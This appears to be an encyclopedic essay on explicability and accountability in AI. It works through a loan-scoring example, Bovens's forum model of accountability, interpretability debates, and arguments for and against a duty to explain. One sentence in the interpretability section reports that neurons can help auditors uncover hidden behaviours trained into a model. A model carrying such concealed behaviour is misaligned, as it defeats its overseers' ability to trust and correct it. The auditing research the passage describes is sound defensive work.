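# Explicability and Accountability in AI Systems

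## What explicability, explanation and accountability mean

Explicability is the principle in artificial intelligence (AI) ethics that people should be able to understand how an AI system works and find out who is responsible for the way it works. The principle matters most where organisations use software to classify or rank people. Banks score loan applicants, insurers sort customers by risk, and card companies flag payments as fraudulent, but the people affected often learn only the result.

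Many statements of AI ethics treat explanation as a condition of accountability. On this view, if nobody can say why a system produced a decision, nobody can properly answer for it, and the people affected lose some control over their own lives. Critics reply that courts and regulators can hold an organisation to account through tests, records and penalties, whatever goes on inside its software. Other critics object that the demand for reasons and openness comes from Western ideas about what a person is. A fair amount of the disagreement arises because the parties sometimes mean different things by "explanation" or "accountability".

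### The principle of explicability

The standard definition of explicability comes from *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019), which compared six sets of AI principles, among them the Asilomar AI Principles and the Montreal Declaration. Most of the 47 principles in these documents fitted under four headings familiar from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. The remaining demand had several names, including "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility", and the paper made it a fifth principle, explicability. It has two parts, intelligibility ("how does it work?", answered for patients and customers as well as engineers) and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). The European Commission's expert group on AI, of which Floridi was a member, largely adopted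 the five principles in its guidelines, and these influenced a recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that reached 42 countries.

Because accountability is half of explicability, the statement "explicability supports accountability" is nearly true by definition. A system with no accountable people behind it would fail the principle of explicability, however well everyone understood it. So the statement gives no reason to think that understanding a system helps anyone hold its makers to account.

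Floridi and Cowls briefly link the two halves. They write that for AI to be just, we must know whom to hold accountable for a serious bad outcome, and that this "would require in turn adequate understanding of why this outcome arose". This claim could be false, since a customer may know that the bank must answer for a wrongful refusal but have no idea how the refusal came about.

An explanation gives its recipient an understandable answer to why a system produced a particular output, or how it produces outputs in general. It is one kind of transparency, which covers any release of information about a system's data, design, tests or use.

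### Why a system can be opaque

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three reasons people fail to understand systems: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, a lack of technical training, and the opacity that comes from machine-learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they run. A court order can end secrecy, since the firm knows what it is hiding, and an expert adviser can make up for a lack of training. Neither does much about the opacity of a learned model, because even the engineers who built it, with full access to its files, may be unable to tell why it gave a particular output.

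This follows from how such models are made. In ordinary software a programmer writes the rule, but in machine learning the programmer writes a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure sets their values. The procedure runs examples through the formula, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The result is a list of numbers that works, and in a large language model there are billions of them. Engineers can look up any weight, but a single weight means very little apart from the others, and no person chose its value, so there is nobody to ask for the reason behind it.

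Researchers disagree about how deep this opacity goes. A neural network consists of small units, called neurons, that each combine signals from other units and pass on a result. In an early image-recognition model, InceptionV1, researchers found a neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that runs out of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same one, so that no neuron can be understood on its own. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence and that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. On this reading, the InceptionV1 neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

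Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers this as a working hypothesis, and colleagues there have since supported it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that only a few neurons matter at a time, short descriptions capture what they do, and their firing is predictable. Others are unpersuaded, including Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings, according to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

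*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measures how many neurons a language model needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the test keeps only the most active neurons and switches off the rest. Across Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed rose, and the largest model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if every neuron had a clear label, a full account of one output from a large model would be a very long list of labels. An engineer might find that list useful, but a customer or a judge probably would not.

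Two leading developers no longer treat full understanding of models as the main aim of their interpretability research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to practical problems, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic. Both teams still see value in looking inside models. One of Lindsey's reasons is that people investigating misbehaving models need interpretability tools now, even if the tools are imperfect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons can help an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in a model that someone has trained further. Such partial insight is growing, but it falls well short of fully explaining why a model produced a given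 output.

### A refused loan

Much of the argument about explanation does not depend on neural networks at all. Take a lender that scores applicants with a short formula, counting income and debt in thousands:

score = income − 2 × debt + 5 × years at address

The lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 5 and two years at the same address scores 40 − 10 + 10 = 40, so the lender refuses the loan. Any one of three changes would have led to approval.

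| What would have been different | Score |
|---|---|
| Income of 50 instead of 40 | 50 − 10 + 10 = 50 |
| No debt instead of a debt of 5 | 40 − 0 + 10 = 50 |
| Four years at the address instead of two | 40 − 10 + 20 = 50 |

Each row gives a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. All three are true, and smaller changes can also be combined. For example, a debt of 2.5 together with three years at the address also comes to 50. The refusal letter has room for one or two such statements, and the lender chooses which to include.

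The reason the lender gives affects what the applicant does next. An applicant who hears about the debt may be able to pay it off and apply again next month. One who hears about the income will probably go away thinking the bank is prudent. Citing the years at the address is more awkward for the lender, because the applicant may ask what staying put has to do with repaying a loan. Under this formula, a year in the same home counts for as much as 5,000 of income, and someone with identical finances who had not moved for four years would have got the loan. A lender that would rather not discuss this can mention the debt and leave out the address without lying.

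The table also doesn't explain why the rule gives five points for a year or sets the threshold at 50. An analyst may have fitted the numbers to past loans, a manager may have wanted fewer approvals, or the lender may have bought the whole formula from another firm. An applicant who accepts the arithmetic but objects to the rule needs to know who answers for it, and even a complete explanation of the score would not include that information.

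### What an explanation can be about

Someone might want three separate things in the example explained. The first is the model, or how it turns inputs into outputs in general. The lender's model is a short formula and a threshold. The second is a single output, here the score of 40 and the refusal. A counterfactual explains an output, and so does a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the score measured against a baseline such as the average applicant (the shares change if the baseline does). The third is the lender's choice to rely on the model. To explain that, the lender would have to say why it scores people this way, what it tested beforehand, which alternatives it rejected and what it does about mistakes.

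The lender's formula is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its working directly. Anyone who has the formula can explain both the model and each output by working through it by hand. It can still be opaque to the applicant, if the lender keeps it secret or the applicant cannot read a formula, but it is not opaque to its makers. A large neural network is too complex to explain this way, so a lender that used one would have to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output has appeared. Unlike the formula, this raises a concern about faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation accurately describes what produced the output.

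The lender's choice to rely on the model needs a separate explanation. This is no harder in principle to give for a neural network than for the formula, because it concerns what people in the organisation knew, tested and decided. Those facts might be recorded in the minutes of a board meeting, but inspecting the model's weights could not reveal them.

### Accountability as a relation

In ordinary use, "accountability" is a looser word than "explanation", and people often mean little more by it than decent behaviour. The most useful narrow definition comes from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a single superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor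 may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but writers on AI have adopted the definition.

In the loan example, a financial regulator (the forum) might require the lender (the actor) to account for its scoring. The lender sends a report on how it built and tested the formula. The regulator asks why the formula counts years at an address, finds the answer poor, judges the practice unfair and imposes a fine or orders a change. If the regulator had found the answer good and closed the case, the lender would still have been accountable, since on Bovens's view sanctions need only be possible. Without that possibility, there is only a "non-committal provision of information". The consequences can also be informal. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still be very effective in getting a wrong put right.

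Bovens states that transparency does not amount to accountability. Openness may be a very important precondition, because it gives forums the information they need, but it does not necessarily lead to scrutiny by any particular forum. A lender that publishes its formula on a website is transparent, but its accountability depends on whether anyone can make it reply. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi write in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, "To be accountable only to oneself means not being accountable at all." They make exposure to outside questioning one of three conditions of accountability, along with recognition of the forum's authority and a limit on the actor's power.

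*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems lack the legal personhood to be the actor in an accountability relationship, and proposes treating a system as a "proxy actor" whose written rationales serve as its account. The rationales are meant to help auditors trace bad behaviour back to training data, and the proposal seems reasonable for that purpose. But it does not make the system accountable in Bovens's sense. A model has no licence to lose and no money to pay a fine, so any consequences have to fall on the people and organisations that built or deployed it.

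Accountability differs from causal responsibility, blame and legal liability, though people easily confuse them. Suppose that the applicant in fact had no debt, and that a clerk typed in 5 by mistake. The correct score was 50, so the clerk's error caused the refusal, which makes the clerk causally responsible. Whether the clerk also deserves blame depends on further facts, such as whether the form was confusing or the clerk had been warned about errors before. Legal liability concerns whom the law requires to compensate the applicant or pay a penalty. Under strict liability, this can be the lender even if nobody there was at fault. Accountability concerns who must explain and face judgement. That may well be the chief executive, who did not cause the error, does not deserve blame for it and may owe the applicant nothing personally. Conversely, Novelli and colleagues observe that a person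 can be morally responsible for something without being accountable to anyone.

These notions do overlap in practice. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a book chapter, quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says that accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". This is hard in large organisations even without AI, because so many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Novelli and colleagues think that opaque AI systems have a similar effect, because biased data, programming errors, misuse or a combination of these can lead to the same bad outcome.

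A forum can get around the problem by holding the organisation to account as a single body, in which case, Bovens notes, it need not work out which official did what. It can also start at the top and let the head of the organisation take the blame. Either way, it can identify the accountable party before it understands anything about the cause, which counts against Floridi and Cowls's claim that one must understand why an outcome arose in order to know whom to hold accountable. The claim looks much stronger where a forum wants to judge each individual by their own contribution. Bovens considers this the most adequate approach morally, because punishment can then be in proportion to what each person did, but it also needs the most information about how the outcome came about.

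### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

When people assert that accountability needs explanation, they may have any of three claims in mind, and different evidence bears on each.

If explanation is necessary for accountability, there can be no accountability without it. One sound counterexample would refute this claim, such as a case in which a forum questioned a decision-maker, judged its conduct on good grounds and could impose consequences, all without the explanation at issue. If explanation is sufficient, people have accountability wherever they receive an explanation. The loan example shows that this is false. The lender could print the formula, the threshold and all three counterfactuals on every letter, but it would still answer to nobody if no court, regulator or complaints body would hear the applicant. Few people explicitly defend sufficiency, but a law that entitles people to an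 explanation and gives them nowhere to take it could deliver accountability only if something like sufficiency were true.

To call explanation helpful is to claim that it makes accountability more likely, easier or better. It can help to varying degrees, and it may help auditors but not applicants. Only evidence about what people do with explanations can establish whether it helps. Explanation may even hinder accountability. For example, the applicant who is told only about the debt has a true explanation but less reason to ask about the address.

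Each claim must also specify whether the explanation is of the model, one output or the organisation's choice to rely on the model. Bovens's definition of accountability includes an obligation to explain, so the claim that explanation is necessary for accountability is in one sense true by definition, much as "explicability supports accountability" was. But the definition requires the actor to explain its own conduct, which for the lender means the decision to score people by this formula and act on the result. It leaves open whether the lender must also be able to explain how the model works, or why it gave this applicant a 40.

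Not everyone accepts that the definition of accountability should include explanation. Novelli and colleagues cite a "purely coercive" sense of the word, in which people are accountable to whoever can punish them for misconduct. This kind of accountability could exist without any explanation, although Novelli and colleagues regard arrangements that lack one of accountability's usual goals, such as reporting or enforcement, as surrogates for the full relation.

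The argument that a lender must explain its model because it must explain its conduct also depends on the premise that an organisation cannot justify relying on a system unless it can explain how the system arrives at its outputs.

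## The case that accountability and autonomy require explanation

Many defenders of explicability accept the premise that an organisation cannot justify relying on a system it cannot explain. They combine it with the idea that accountability means answering to a forum. Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. An actor is accountable for a decision only if it can give a forum reasons that the forum can assess.
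2. Where the decision rests on an AI system's output, those reasons include why the system gave that output.
3. An opaque system supplies no such reasons.
4. So a decision-maker that relies on an opaque system cannot be fully accountable for the decision.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and opponents mostly dispute step 2. Many defenders of this argument also appeal to autonomy, arguing that people lose control over their lives when they cannot understand the decisions that shape them. This claim could be true even if the accountability argument failed.

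### The accountability argument

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes a case that makes the argument look plausible. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model that rated schoolteachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. An outside firm had built the complex, proprietary model, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how anyone who could not explain a measure could justify using it to judge people.

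Step 1 comes almost directly from Bovens's definition of accountability. Novelli and colleagues support defining it this way because accountability often acts as a counterweight to delegation. The residents of a city let officials hire and fire on their behalf, and in return the officials let someone check how they use that power. Whoever does the checking has to be in a position to disagree, so a list of dismissed teachers would not be enough. A complete and accurate printout of every number in the model would not be enough either, because a tribunal could not use it.

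In support of step 2, defenders can point out that the rating was the city's reason for the dismissals. If a head teacher had fired someone because of an inspector's bad report, a tribunal would want to know what the inspector saw, and there seems to be no reason to ask less about a model's report. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, makes a similar point about a doctor who accepts a model's diagnosis of skin cancer without understanding how the model works or when to rely on it. Cheon asks how this doctor can be responsible to the patient, even if the model is more accurate than human doctors.

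Opponents reply that the city could give the measure's proven reliability as its reason instead. They say the forum needs a justification for relying on the system, and good test results can provide one. *Justifiability and AI* defends a demand of this general kind by distinguishing motivating reasons, which led someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act whether or not anyone had them in mind. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification* also calls for "justifiable AI", meaning systems whose decisions fit a society's rules and norms.

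This reply supports the city's policy better than it supports any one dismissal. Suppose the measure rates 95 of every 100 teachers correctly. The city can cite that figure to all 100, including the five who were rated wrongly, so it does not help a tribunal tell whether the teacher in front of it is one of the five. An explanation of why this teacher scored badly might help, for example by showing that the model had counted pupils the teacher never taught. But the tribunal could also send someone to watch the teacher's lessons, which might settle the matter without any explanation of the model.

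Step 2 is therefore most convincing where nobody can check the output independently. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) gives the example of a judge who keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts that the defendant will be rearrested. Since the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right. Researchers could test the algorithm on defendants whom judges did release, but those people probably looked safer to begin with.

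Software can attach a post-hoc explanation to almost any output, which complicates step 3. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that such explanations do not give a forum what it needs. A tiny change to the input can produce a very different explanation even when the output stays the same. Someone who disputes the explanation is disputing a separate method's approximation, not the model's own working. A list of influential inputs also does not show whether the result complies with any rule or standard, a point for which Leonelli cites Buttaboni and Floridi's 2026 article on AI opacity in European regulation.

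Leonelli goes too far in suggesting that nobody can challenge a model through a post-hoc explanation. "With no debt, the system would have approved the loan" is a claim about the model, and anyone who can rerun the model can check it. But the claim does not show that the system was right to count the debt, so the complaint about missing standards is harder to answer.

Leonelli's remedy is to have an inspectable model do the reasoning. In a proposed design for deciding welfare claims, a language model reads the claimant's documents and fills in a set of facts, such as income, residency, employment status and contribution record. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables joined by explicit probabilities, then works out eligibility from those facts. If the facts are inconsistent, the network makes the language model check the documents again. The claimant gets a record of the reasoning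 and can challenge any part of it.

Leonelli does not claim to have built this system, and its language model would still be opaque. But a claimant whose residency the model got wrong could find the false entry and have it corrected without learning why the model misread the form. So even in a design by a firm defender of explanation, accountability requires only an explanation detailed enough for people to find and dispute the step that went wrong.

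Another challenge to step 3 is that humans are opaque too. Judges cannot inspect their own brains, and what people say about their motives is often rationalisation. If such opacity ruled out accountability, no official would ever have been accountable. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure replies that the comparison treats minds as isolated units and overlooks the social and institutional side of human reasoning. Lazar answers similarly. An institution can say what procedure it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale it recorded and whether it treated like cases alike, without examining anyone's private motives.

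This is a good defence of human officials, but it weakens the argument against opaque systems. If records of procedure and evidence can make a human decision accountable, similar records might do the same for a decision that used an opaque model. Lazar accepts that algorithmic decision-making could in principle meet the same demands, and Maclure thinks that institutional answers to opacity are often more trustworthy than technical ones. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* also questions whether the decision-maker must supply the reasons, since others can find them in the surrounding norms and practices.

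The word "fully" in step 4 also matters, because a city that cannot explain its ratings can still lose a lawsuit, pay compensation or replace its managers. But if the premises are right, it cannot give the forum a proper justification to weigh, so the forum would have to penalise the city or let it off without knowing whether the dismissals were sound.

### Deciding who should decide

In the autonomy arguments, opacity harms people by reducing their control, and it matters whose control is at stake. Floridi and Cowls are mainly concerned with control over delegation. In their view, people may hand decisions to a machine as long as they choose which ones to hand over and can take them back, as a pilot can switch off the automatic pilot. They call this "meta-autonomy", or a "decide-to-delegate" model. It requires explicability because people need to know how the AI system would act in their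 place to judge well who should decide.

This requirement is fairly modest. A pilot needs to know what the autopilot does in fog or when a sensor fails, and test flights can show this even if nobody explains the software. Cheon similarly accepts that nobody needs to explain how a pill works in the body if it has proved safe and effective and we know when to take it and when not to.

The argument also applies only to the autonomy of whoever delegates the decision. A bank that hands its loan decisions to a model chooses to do so and can change its mind. The applicant had no say in that choice, so defending the applicant's autonomy requires a different argument.

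### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh starts from the position of the decision subject, the person a decision is about. Vredenburgh's example of what can go wrong is Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is accused of. He cannot avoid breaking rules he does not know or contest a charge that nobody will state. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to further them within an institution.

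This interest includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and getting mistakes or unfairness put right. Planning depends partly on being able to correct mistakes, since there is little point in spending years on a qualification if a clerical error could cancel it and nobody would listen. Vredenburgh thinks the interest is strong enough to justify a right to explanation within hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, including private ones that hand out important goods such as credit.

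To plan, people need a causal explanation, which gives the relevant rule and what generally brings about the result it rewards. To influence a rule or contest its use, they need a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons in its favour. Vredenburgh's example is the repeal of US rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all data equally. If the regulator had asked the public, without explanation, whether providers should have to do this, many people would not have known what the question meant, let alone what to consider in answering it.

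Neither kind of explanation requires reconstructing how a model computed one person's result. Vredenburgh illustrates this with an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, widely known as Robodebt, which spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. A seasonal worker who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. The government could then demand repayment of benefits that the worker had properly claimed while out of work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing exactly how the system had handled their own case.

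Robodebt's method was simple arithmetic, but a neural network has no such rule to publish. Vredenburgh suggests using a simpler model that imitates the complex one and has explicit rules, though these may be somewhat inaccurate, and testing whether the two models agree on new cases. For high-stakes decisions that impose harms or withhold entitlements, Vredenburgh would forbid an opaque procedure if it left people unable to learn how to comply. When institutions distribute benefits, such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided it leaves the competitors equally well placed.

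Explanations take time and money to produce and to understand, and Vredenburgh accepts that a right must not impose intolerable burdens on anyone. Explanations tailored to each person would burden decision-makers too much, and simple ones may be useless to someone who does not know how the institution works. Vredenburgh would therefore require only high-level descriptions of the rules and give people free access to experts who can interpret them. Caseworkers in welfare offices already do this. When Indiana automated its welfare system, a state senator complained that people received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had anyone to call to find out which paper or signature was missing.

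Vredenburgh describes explanations as necessary for informed self-advocacy, but only in the sense that they protect this interest better than the alternatives do. This is weaker than claiming that nobody can hold a decision-maker to account without an explanation, and one of Vredenburgh's own cases shows the difference. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this evidence to file discrimination complaints with the responsible US agency, even though none of the employers had given an explanation.

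Vredenburgh answers that most applicants, without a lawyer for a father, would not have known what the evidence meant. True, but a free expert could have told them, as Behm's father told him. The case supports expert help at least as strongly as it supports explanations. Others doubt the right more generally, including Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), who argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

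Vredenburgh accepts that explanation is not sufficient and that people also need an appeals process to overturn a decision. But an appeals process does not help people who do not know whether they should appeal.

### Counterfactuals as advice

Counterfactual explanations seem well suited to helping people plan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed them in 2018 as a way to inform people "without opening the black box". To find one, a lender can change the inputs and rerun the model until the decision changes. This works for a neural network as well as for a short formula.

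But advice of this kind is useful only while the rule stays the same. In the loan example, an applicant who spends two more years at the same address to gain ten points may find that the lender has since raised its threshold from 50 to 60. Applicants also cannot make some changes, so an explanation such as "if your income had been 50 instead of 40" may be true but unhelpful.

Vredenburgh also wants people to learn what generally leads to repayment, the outcome the lender cares about, which is a further reason to prefer causal explanations to counterfactuals. A counterfactual describes what would change the score. Paying off a debt may make someone better able to repay a new loan, but staying in an unsuitable flat for ten points probably does not, even though it raises the score. Advice about real causes would discourage this kind of gaming. But an applicant who followed only that advice might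 move house and lose the points, so Vredenburgh's causal explanations also include the scoring rule.

### Power and public reasons

Some political philosophers derive a demand for explanation from the idea that those who hold power over others must be able to justify it to them. A well-known source of this idea is John Rawls's account of public reason, which *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) summarises. Rawls argues that because reasonable people disagree about religion and morality, they should justify the essentials of a constitution by appeal to widely accepted beliefs, common sense and uncontroversial science. A religious doctrine would not qualify, because other reasonable people may reject it.

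Maclure uses the idea of public reason to argue that organisations that automate their decisions should have a legal duty to show that they can explain and justify the ones that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. People cannot judge whether a reason is acceptable if nobody can tell them what it is. But Rawls was concerned with the essentials of a constitution, not with decisions like a bank's credit scoring. To extend the demand to such decisions, one has to show that they are an exercise of power that calls for similar justification.

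Lazar argues that computational systems allow a few people to shape the prospects of many others. COMPAS, a program owned by a private company, informs US courts' decisions about detention before trial. The company's chief executive could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Previously, no individual could do this without going through legislatures or courts. Lazar holds that people who use such systems to govern, by setting and enforcing an institution's norms, must have good aims, exercise power in the right way, and have the right to exercise it.

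Lazar derives from this a publicity requirement that members of the community must be able to tell whether those who govern them meet these conditions. In one of Lazar's examples, a town uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables, tells only those residents, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. The stranger may be a constable, but you cannot find out, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority over anyone.

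Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations first to the political community and only then to decision subjects, because the requirement concerns the legitimacy of power. They need not send an explanation with every decision, but they must be able to produce one on request, and it must make sense to a reasonably competent citizen. The explanation can often describe a whole decision system instead of a single result. Lazar's requirement differs from Vredenburgh's right, which individuals hold for their own purposes.

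According to Lazar, citizens need to know which rules a system applies, whether the data behind it were appropriate evidence, whether it treats like cases alike, and whether a trivial change to the input would have reversed the outcome. They also need to see what each person contributed to the decision, and an audit trail that leads from the decision-maker back to someone with democratic authority. Lazar states that none of this requires a detailed account of how a complex model operates. Much of it concerns people and records, and testers could check the effect of trivial changes by running the model repeatedly.

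Lazar comes closest to asking for an explanation of the model itself when arguing that the powerful should make the right decisions for the right reasons. A system might rely on a correlation that isn't causal, so Lazar thinks developers should, where possible, build models that let people identify how much each feature contributed. Lazar compares a community that relies on inscrutable models to a person who obeys an astrologer. Even if everything turns out well, that person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. The comparison is persuasive about deciding blindly, but less so about a community that has tested a model thoroughly and chosen it for its results, because that community, unlike the astrologer's client, understands one good reason for what it is doing.

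Many critics who say that accuracy matters more than explanation, especially in medicine, have tested models in mind. A patient choosing between a treatment that doctors could explain and one that worked better would probably take the second. Lazar agrees about this case but denies that it generalises. Medical researchers can run randomised trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and patients and doctors usually want the same thing. Those conditions are often absent when a state or company uses a model on people whose interests conflict with its own. Even within medicine, experts disagree about whether explanation is needed. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

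### A duty that can give way

Most of these arguments allow exceptions, and Cheon builds exceptions into the duty itself. Cheon treats explicability as a prima facie duty, which holds unless there is a good enough reason to override it, just as a medical emergency can override a promise to meet a friend. The duty covers systems used to assess people's abilities, character or other properties in ways that affect their lives, so it does not apply to AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Developers bear the duty most directly, but they share it with the organisations that commission systems and the regulators that oversee them.

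Several values can outweigh the duty. An opaque model may diagnose patients more accurately, an emergency service may not have time for explanations, and a full account of a hiring decision could reveal an applicant's private information. Cheon adds that any such trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept it. This is in slight tension with the skin cancer example. Even if accuracy justifies using the unexplained model, the doctor still has to answer to the patient for relying on it. Either the doctor becomes less accountable, which the gain in accuracy may justify, or evidence of accuracy is a sufficient answer, in which case step 2 of the accountability argument fails for this decision.

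Cheon gives the duty two purposes. Explanations let decision-makers use a system autonomously, accepting or rejecting its advice on informed grounds, and they let decision subjects have warranted trust in it. The trust must be warranted because a soothing explanation might increase people's trust in a bad system, and nobody has a moral duty to bring that about. Following other philosophers of trust, Cheon holds that trustworthiness takes competence and responsiveness to the interests of the person relying on you. Software can be competent but cannot be responsive, so people trust or distrust the whole arrangement of people, machines and institutions.

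According to Cheon, decision subjects expect this arrangement to be fair and unbiased, and explicability is needed to check that it is. It is harder to explain why testing and certification, which can justify trust in a pill, could not do the same for a loan model. Cheon answers that good performance does not guarantee trustworthiness where people are also entitled to due process. This makes sense for a court or a welfare office, but it applies less obviously to the many private decisions in which people are entitled to very little process by law or custom.

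### Who needs which explanation

Cheon argues that explanations have two recipients because they serve two purposes. The philosopher Scott Robbins holds that only the decision-maker needs the explanation, partly because a refused applicant could not tell whether a given debt ratio was a good reason for refusal. Cheon replies that the applicant can need an explanation even if it is not enough on its own, since judging the decision also takes background knowledge.

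The same reasoning extends to the other arguments. In the loan example, each purpose calls for a different explanation.

| Purpose | Who needs the explanation | What it has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the lender's conduct | A regulator or court | Why the lender chose the formula, how it tested it, and its grounds for a disputed refusal |
| Deciding when to rely on the score | The loan officer | What the score measures and where it tends to go wrong |
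| Getting a different result next time | The applicant | The rule, and changes within the applicant's power that would satisfy it |
| Correcting a mistake | The applicant or an adviser | The facts the lender used, the rule it applied and the reasons for that rule |
| Deciding whether lenders should have this power | Citizens and their representatives | The rules and data in use, who authorised them, and whether like cases get like treatment |

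An explanation that works for one of these people may be useless to another. Suppose the score works badly for people who recently moved to the country, because they haven't had time to build up years at an address. A loan officer who knows this can look at their applications more carefully. An applicant who arrived last month can't use this information to plan, but it does give them a good reason to ask for a human review.

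What a counterfactual should vary depends on its purpose. One meant as advice should vary things the applicant can change, such as debt. Lazar proposes counterfactuals for checking whether a system treats like cases alike, and these vary things that should make no difference, such as race. This check is difficult to do well because a model can infer race from other data, so changing only the race entry may not change the result even if the model discriminates. A lender could give every applicant accurate advice about debt and still treat some groups unfairly, and no applicant could tell from their own letter.

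## The case against a general duty to make AI explicable

Some opponents of a general duty of explicability still see value in explanations. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, would forbid opaque systems in many of the cases that most worry the duty's defenders. Robbins objects to a principle that applies to AI as such, and finds this kind of principle in statements by Microsoft, Google and several campaign groups. Robbins takes its purpose to be to let a person accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a system's decisions. An explanation serves that purpose only if it gives the considerations behind a decision, so that someone can judge whether they justify it.

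### Decisions and deciders

Robbins's first argument starts from a family example. Robbins expects an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but nobody minds if she suddenly starts dancing and shrugs when asked why. The need for an explanation comes from the act that hurt someone, so it would be odd to conclude that children must be "explicable".

Robbins thinks the same is true of software. A refused loan calls for an explanation whether a clerk, a formula or a neural network made the decision. A fraud alert on a credit card does not call for one, because the bank locks the card only until the customer confirms the payment, and the customer knows best whether it was genuine. The customer only needs the system to perform well compared with other methods.

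Defenders of explicability often add a qualification that seems to meet this point. Floridi and co-authors ask for explicability in "socially significant decisions", and Cheon limits the duty to systems that assess people in ways that affect their lives. Robbins replies that anyone who spells out such a qualification is listing the decisions that need explanations, and that the resulting principle has nothing to do with AI. This seems right, and a rule about decisions has the practical advantage of also covering a bank manager who refuses loans on a hunch.

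However, the technology still affects when a regulator should ask questions. A manager who refuses a loan can usually give some reason afterwards. A lender that buys an opaque model may lose that ability, and this is cheaper to discover before the purchase. The use of an output can also change while the model stays the same. If the bank used its fraud score to close accounts, customers could no longer correct a mistake by confirming a payment, and by Robbins's own test the bank would owe them an explanation.

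### Uses where little can go wrong

Robbins also argues that a general principle would keep people from using AI where it does no harm. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Ke Jie without explaining its moves, and nobody was at risk. A more serious example is Corti's software, which listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of cardiac arrest. According to press reports in 2018, it was 93 percent accurate, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins holds that this software cannot cause harm, because if it misses a cardiac arrest, the patient is no worse off than without it.

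That is true only if operators stay as alert as before. Robbins mentions the worry that they might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software raises the alarm, in which case a patient could die if the software missed one. Robbins's example of software that classifies photographs of moles has a similar difficulty. If it labels a mole malignant, the patient has a biopsy, so a false alarm does limited damage. But Robbins does not discuss the risk that a false all-clear could leave a cancer untreated.

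The mole software also performed poorly on dark skin. Robbins treats this as a performance failure, since the software did not use skin colour as a reason for its results. This is a good point against relying on explanations to reveal unfairness. An explanation of one patient's result would probably not have exposed the problem, but comparing error rates across groups would have.

Cancer and cardiac arrest are high-risk matters. The software's role is tolerable because a person or a further test usually checks its output before it affects the patient, and because testers can measure its error rate. These examples therefore support relying on tested performance more than they support an exemption for trivial uses.

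### The catch

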